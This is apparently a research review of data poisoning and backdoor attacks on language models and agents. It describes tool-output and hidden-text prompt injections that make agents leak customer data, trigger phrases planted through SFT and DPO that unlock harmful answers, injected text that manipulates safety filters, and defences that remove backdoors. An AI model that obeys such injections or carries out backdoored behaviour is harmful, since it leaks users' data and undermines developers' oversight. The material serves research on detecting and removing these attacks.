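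On τ-Bench, the attacker controlled one of the agent's tools and used its output to tell the agent to make a compliance call, which sent out the customer's name and address. On WebArena, the attacker used hidden text to tell AI agents that they had to register their goal at a certain address before using the site.

The WebArena attack also had to get through the developer's quality control. A 70-billion-parameter model explored websites, a second copy worked out what task the steps had accomplished, and a third scored the result. Only high-scoring traces entered the training set, which still contained 1,242 poisoned steps among about 54,000, or 2.3%. On τ-Bench, 200 of 4,000 traces contained the attack.

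The researchers tested the student after fine-tuning by showing it the same instructions that had fooled the teacher. These instructions are a prompt injection, which the student might have followed even without poisoning, so the researchers also measured how often it followed them before fine-tuning.

| Setting | Obeyed the injection before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on poisoned traces |
|---|---|---|
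| τ-Bench | 17% | 100% |
| WebArena | 41% | 91.7% |

The attack made both students much more likely to carry out the injected command, but the WebArena student already did so 41% of the time before fine-tuning, almost half the final rate. The attack's true effect could be smaller than the increase from 41%, because the student also got better at ordinary tasks, completing only 0.6% of them before fine-tuning and 16.3% afterwards. An agent that can barely use a browser may lack the skill to carry out an injected command, so fine-tuning on clean traces might have raised the 41% too. A student trained that way would have been a better baseline.

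The attacker also has to plant the full injection again when the student model is in use. An attacker who supplies traces can instead use a harmless-looking privacy notice, because the model has already learned the malicious instruction and the notice does not have to contain it.

This difference also affected detection. Boisvert and colleagues ran four safety filters over the training data, and none caught more than 8% of the examples from the attacker who supplied traces. One filter, AprielGuard, caught 69.3% of the poisoned steps from the tampered websites without flagging any clean ones, presumably because those steps still contained the injection. Two other filters caught none of these steps, and the researchers think the injection text had manipulated the filters.

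AprielGuard would leave about 380 poisoned steps in the WebArena data. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this is enough, since the direct attack began to have some effect at 225 steps. But its 99.1% success rate came with 454 steps, and success can change abruptly between those two numbers. Nobody trained a student on the filtered data to test whether 380 steps are enough.

#### What still differs between the three attackers

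| The attacker supplies | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | 99.7% with 200 poisoned traces | 99.1% with 454 poisoned steps |
| The base model | Over 90% after clean fine-tuning | 100% after clean fine-tuning |
| A tampered environment | 100% with 200 poisoned traces | 91.7% with 1,242 poisoned steps |

The attacker's goal is the same in every row, but much besides access differs. The attacker who supplied the base model used a far higher poison rate, and on τ-Bench the researchers tested that attacker's method on airline tasks instead of shop tasks. The triggers also differ, and the WebArena students weren't all built on the same model.

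The closest match is on τ-Bench, where the trace supplier and the attacker who tampered with the environment each had 200 poisoned traces in the training data of a 7-billion-parameter student model. With that many traces, both succeeded almost every time, so we can't tell which attacker has the advantage. A comparison at 80 to 100 traces, where the direct attack went from failure to success, would be more informative.

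The number of poisoned traces also doesn't reflect the main disadvantage of having less access. A vendor can write 100 poisoned traces and deliver them, while an attacker with a website has to get the developer's agent to visit the site, follow the injected instructions and pass quality control about 100 times. Boisvert and colleagues imagine an attacker who controls a large pool of websites, but they placed the injections in the simulated environment themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how many sites an attacker would need.

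In all three attacks, training also ended with supervised fine-tuning. The researchers expect reinforcement learning that rewards only completed tasks to leave the backdoor in place, since the agent still completes its tasks, but they didn't test this.

### Attackers who have to guess

Researchers who study image classifiers have varied the attacker's knowledge more systematically. In 2018, Suciu and colleagues proposed the FAIL model, which describes an attacker by what they know about the victim's features, learning algorithm and training instances, and by their leverage, meaning which features they can change. This covers cases that a division into white-box and black-box attackers would miss, such as an attacker who knows the algorithm but none of the data.

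*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild et al., 2021) tested a range of published attacks under the same conditions. The results depended heavily on details of the setup. The attacks that did best when the attacker could inspect the victim's network lost most of their success against a network the attacker hadn't seen.

In those attacks, the attacker slightly altered the pixels of a training image so that the network's internal representation of it resembled that of the target image. The label stayed correct, and a person would not notice the change. But a different network represents images differently, so the alteration no longer had the intended effect.

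Later results are more mixed. In the data-ordering attacks of Shumailov and colleagues, hiding the model from the attacker made the attack much less effective with small batches but hardly affected it with larger ones. How much limited access weakens an attack therefore depends on the attack and its settings, even when the goal is the same.

Text backdoors in language models depend much less on the victim's internals. Any model that learns to predict a document linking a file path to a command also learns that link, so the attacker in Hu et al. could succeed without knowing the architecture or the tokenizer. The mock conversations, which required guessing the chat format, did far worse than plain statements of the rule, perhaps partly because the format was wrong.

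In the experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, the attackers needed to know the agent's interface but not its weights. Developers often publish the interface, so hiding the weights would protect an agent less than it protected the image classifiers.

### Poisoning one stage or two

An attacker's success can also depend on which stage of post-training they can access. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* tested four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The goal was always to make the model answer harmful requests that ended with "I need an honest answer, no games."

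During SFT, the attacker added this phrase to some harmful requests and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. During preference training, the attacker added the phrase to some prompts and swapped the labels so that the worse answer was marked as preferred. In both stages, the attacker changed only data.

With 2% of the refusal examples poisoned, the ASR after SFT was above 90%. Clean preference training, using either direct preference optimisation (DPO) or reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, then reduced it to nearly zero, so an attacker who could poison only the SFT data would have failed.

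#### How DPO combined the two attacks

The next table gives results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model after DPO. The preference data came from the same collection of about 42,500 comparisons that Rando and Tramèr poisoned, which allows a rough count of examples if the researchers used all of it.

| Share of refusal examples poisoned in SFT | Share of pairs poisoned in DPO | Approximate number of poisoned examples | ASR |
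|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 180 | 0% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 300 | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 450 | 100% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 640 | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 850 | 100% |

The researchers conclude that splitting a fixed budget of 1.5% between the stages works better than using it all in one. But the 1.5% for the split attack is a sum of percentages of two datasets of very different sizes. The split attack used about 30% fewer poisoned examples than the DPO-only attack and still did better, so the case for splitting is stronger than it appears from the percentages.

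The attack that poisoned 2% of the SFT data and 0.5% of the DPO data used only about 300 poisoned examples, while the attack that reached 100% success used 450. The first attack's lower success is therefore not surprising, even though the researchers describe it as having a larger budget.

#### Why reinforcement learning needed both

With reinforcement learning, poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect unless the attacker had also poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data. Poisoning both worked on the larger models, but the attack failed on the 1.7-billion-parameter model even when the attacker poisoned 10% of the preference data.

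Rando and Tramèr had succeeded with poison in about 5% of the reward model's training data and none in the SFT data, so this attack doesn't always need both stages. The results probably differ because the later study's SFT data taught its models thousands of refusals. If a model always refuses, the corrupted reward model has no harmful answers to reward. Poisoning the SFT data makes the model produce some.

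DPO doesn't have this limit, because the training data contains both answers. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before DPO. Swapping the labels of $y^+$ and $y^-$ reverses the direction of training on that pair, even if the model would never have written either answer.

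But the loss depends only on the difference between the two terms. If the first term falls by 1 and the second by 3, the difference rises by 2 and the loss improves, even though both answers have become less likely. A model can therefore learn to favour the attacker's answer over the alternative without becoming likely to write it.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar result. The researchers poisoned 10% of the pairs used to train two models with DPO. The share of poisoned pairs on which the model favoured the attacker's answer rose from 6.5% to 98.7% for one model and from 1.3% to 99.6% for the other, but success on new prompts remained limited. The researchers suggest the same explanation, that DPO optimises a relative preference.

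That seems to conflict with the 100% that *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* reports with only 2% poison. The studies used different models, and one trained small adapters while the other trained all the weights. Either difference could explain the conflict. Still, the conflict means an attacker can't count on DPO poison working just because the model has learned the poisoned pairs.

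#### Two attackers who don't cooperate

In the experiments above, the same attacker poisoned both stages with the same trigger. The researchers also tested two independent attackers on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each poisoning 1% of a different stage with a different trigger. The researchers scored the model's answers with a clean reward model, which gives lower scores to more harmful answers.

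Without a trigger, the average score was 1.14. The DPO attacker's trigger lowered it to −5.23, and the SFT attacker's trigger only to 0.44. With both triggers in the prompt, the scores were similar to those for the DPO trigger alone. The DPO attacker, who acted later, lowered the score much more, and the SFT attacker gained little from the DPO attacker's poison. The two would probably have to agree on a trigger to combine their attacks effectively.

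A longer pipeline also favoured the attacker with access to a later stage. When a clean DPO stage came between SFT and reinforcement learning, it suppressed the SFT backdoor, and a poisoned reward model couldn't restore it. But a backdoor planted in the DPO stage persisted into reinforcement learning.

This result weakens one of the study's conclusions, that clean preference training deactivates an SFT backdoor without eliminating it. That conclusion rests on runs in which SFT poison made a poisoned DPO stage more effective. But the preference training in those runs was never clean, so the backdoor may have survived because nothing had removed it. The three-stage experiment is the closest to a direct test, and the suppressed backdoor stayed suppressed there. A better test would measure whether replanting the backdoor after clean DPO takes fewer examples than planting it the first time.

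### Why clean DPO removed one backdoor and not another

In the pretraining experiments of Hu and colleagues, clean DPO lowered the ASR only from 92.0% to 91.3%. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean DPO lowered it from over 90% to almost zero. Several differences between the studies could explain this gap, but some of them don't fit the numbers.

The finished model of Hu and colleagues still ran the command in 50.9% of single tries, so the way of counting successes doesn't explain the difference between the two studies' results. But the other study's count could have missed a weak remaining backdoor. If a backdoor works on 1% of single tries, a test with one try per prompt would record a success rate near zero, while a test with 32 tries per prompt would record at least one success for about 28% of prompts.

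A backdoor's strength alone doesn't explain whether it survives DPO either. The weaker trigger of Hu and colleagues, the row of rare punctuation marks, had an ASR of just 13.1% in their largest model before DPO and 13.8% after it. If DPO removed weakly learned behavior, it should have removed this backdoor first.

The clean data was also similar, because both studies ran DPO on the comparisons about harmless behaviour in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. The two backdoors related to that data very differently.

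The SFT backdoor made the model answer harmful requests, which the harmlessness comparisons train it not to do. The comparisons don't contain the trigger, but their effect is general enough to carry over to requests that do. The agent backdoor made the model download and run a script during ordinary computer work. Comparisons between polite refusals and harmful advice don't involve file paths, so they provide little training signal against that behaviour.

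This is the most convincing explanation, and it matches the federated experiments, where backdoors lasted if honest clients had no data that contradicted them. Results from Ersoy and colleagues partly support it too. Their backdoor also made a model answer harmful requests, and safety training weakened the backdoor without removing it.

The entry point may still contribute. Hu and colleagues planted roughly half a million documents during pretraining, while the SFT attacker had at most 180 examples in the runs that ended with clean DPO. Researchers could separate the two explanations by planting the malicious command through SFT, or the harmful answers through pretraining, and then running the same DPO stage on both.

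#### Later training that targets triggers

Other experiments kept the planted backdoors the same and varied what happened afterwards. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, considered a company that has downloaded an agent and suspects it has a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger. The company plants a second backdoor and trains the agent to ignore it, hoping that the unknown one will disappear as well.

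The researchers planted backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter model that calls tools. The triggers included place names, network addresses and foreign languages, and the planted actions included deleting files and transferring money. Before any defence, the backdoors worked nearly 100% of the time.

Planting the second backdoor already erased about 56% of the original backdoors in 115 experiments. The exact figure is uncertain because the paper also reports that some part of the original survived in 44 experiments, which implies that 62% were erased. In 19 of those 44, the original trigger set off the company's planted action instead of the attacker's. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original action never survived intact.

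Training the agent to ignore the second trigger removed nearly all of the rest. The original backdoor fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the agent learned to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when it learned to announce the trigger and refuse.

These results look very different from those of Boisvert and colleagues, whose backdoors survived thousands of clean examples. Both groups fine-tuned poisoned agents on tool use, but the company's training repeatedly showed the agent ignoring a trigger unrelated to the attacker's, while the clean examples of Boisvert and colleagues never showed it ignoring a trigger. An attacker who supplies base models can therefore expect a backdoor to survive ordinary fine-tuning much more reliably than it would survive training that teaches the agent to ignore triggers.

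An attacker who controls the model's training can try to resist this defence by planting several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four backdoors, the new one planted by the defender erased only about 36% of the originals. Training the agent to ignore the new backdoor still removed the originals in 19 of 21 cases.

Part of a backdoor may remain in a model after it stops affecting the model's behavior. Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger in the internal activity of one cleaned model's middle layers, although the model behaved normally. Whether an attacker could use such traces to restore the backdoor with less data is a separate question that can't be settled by measuring the ASR alone.
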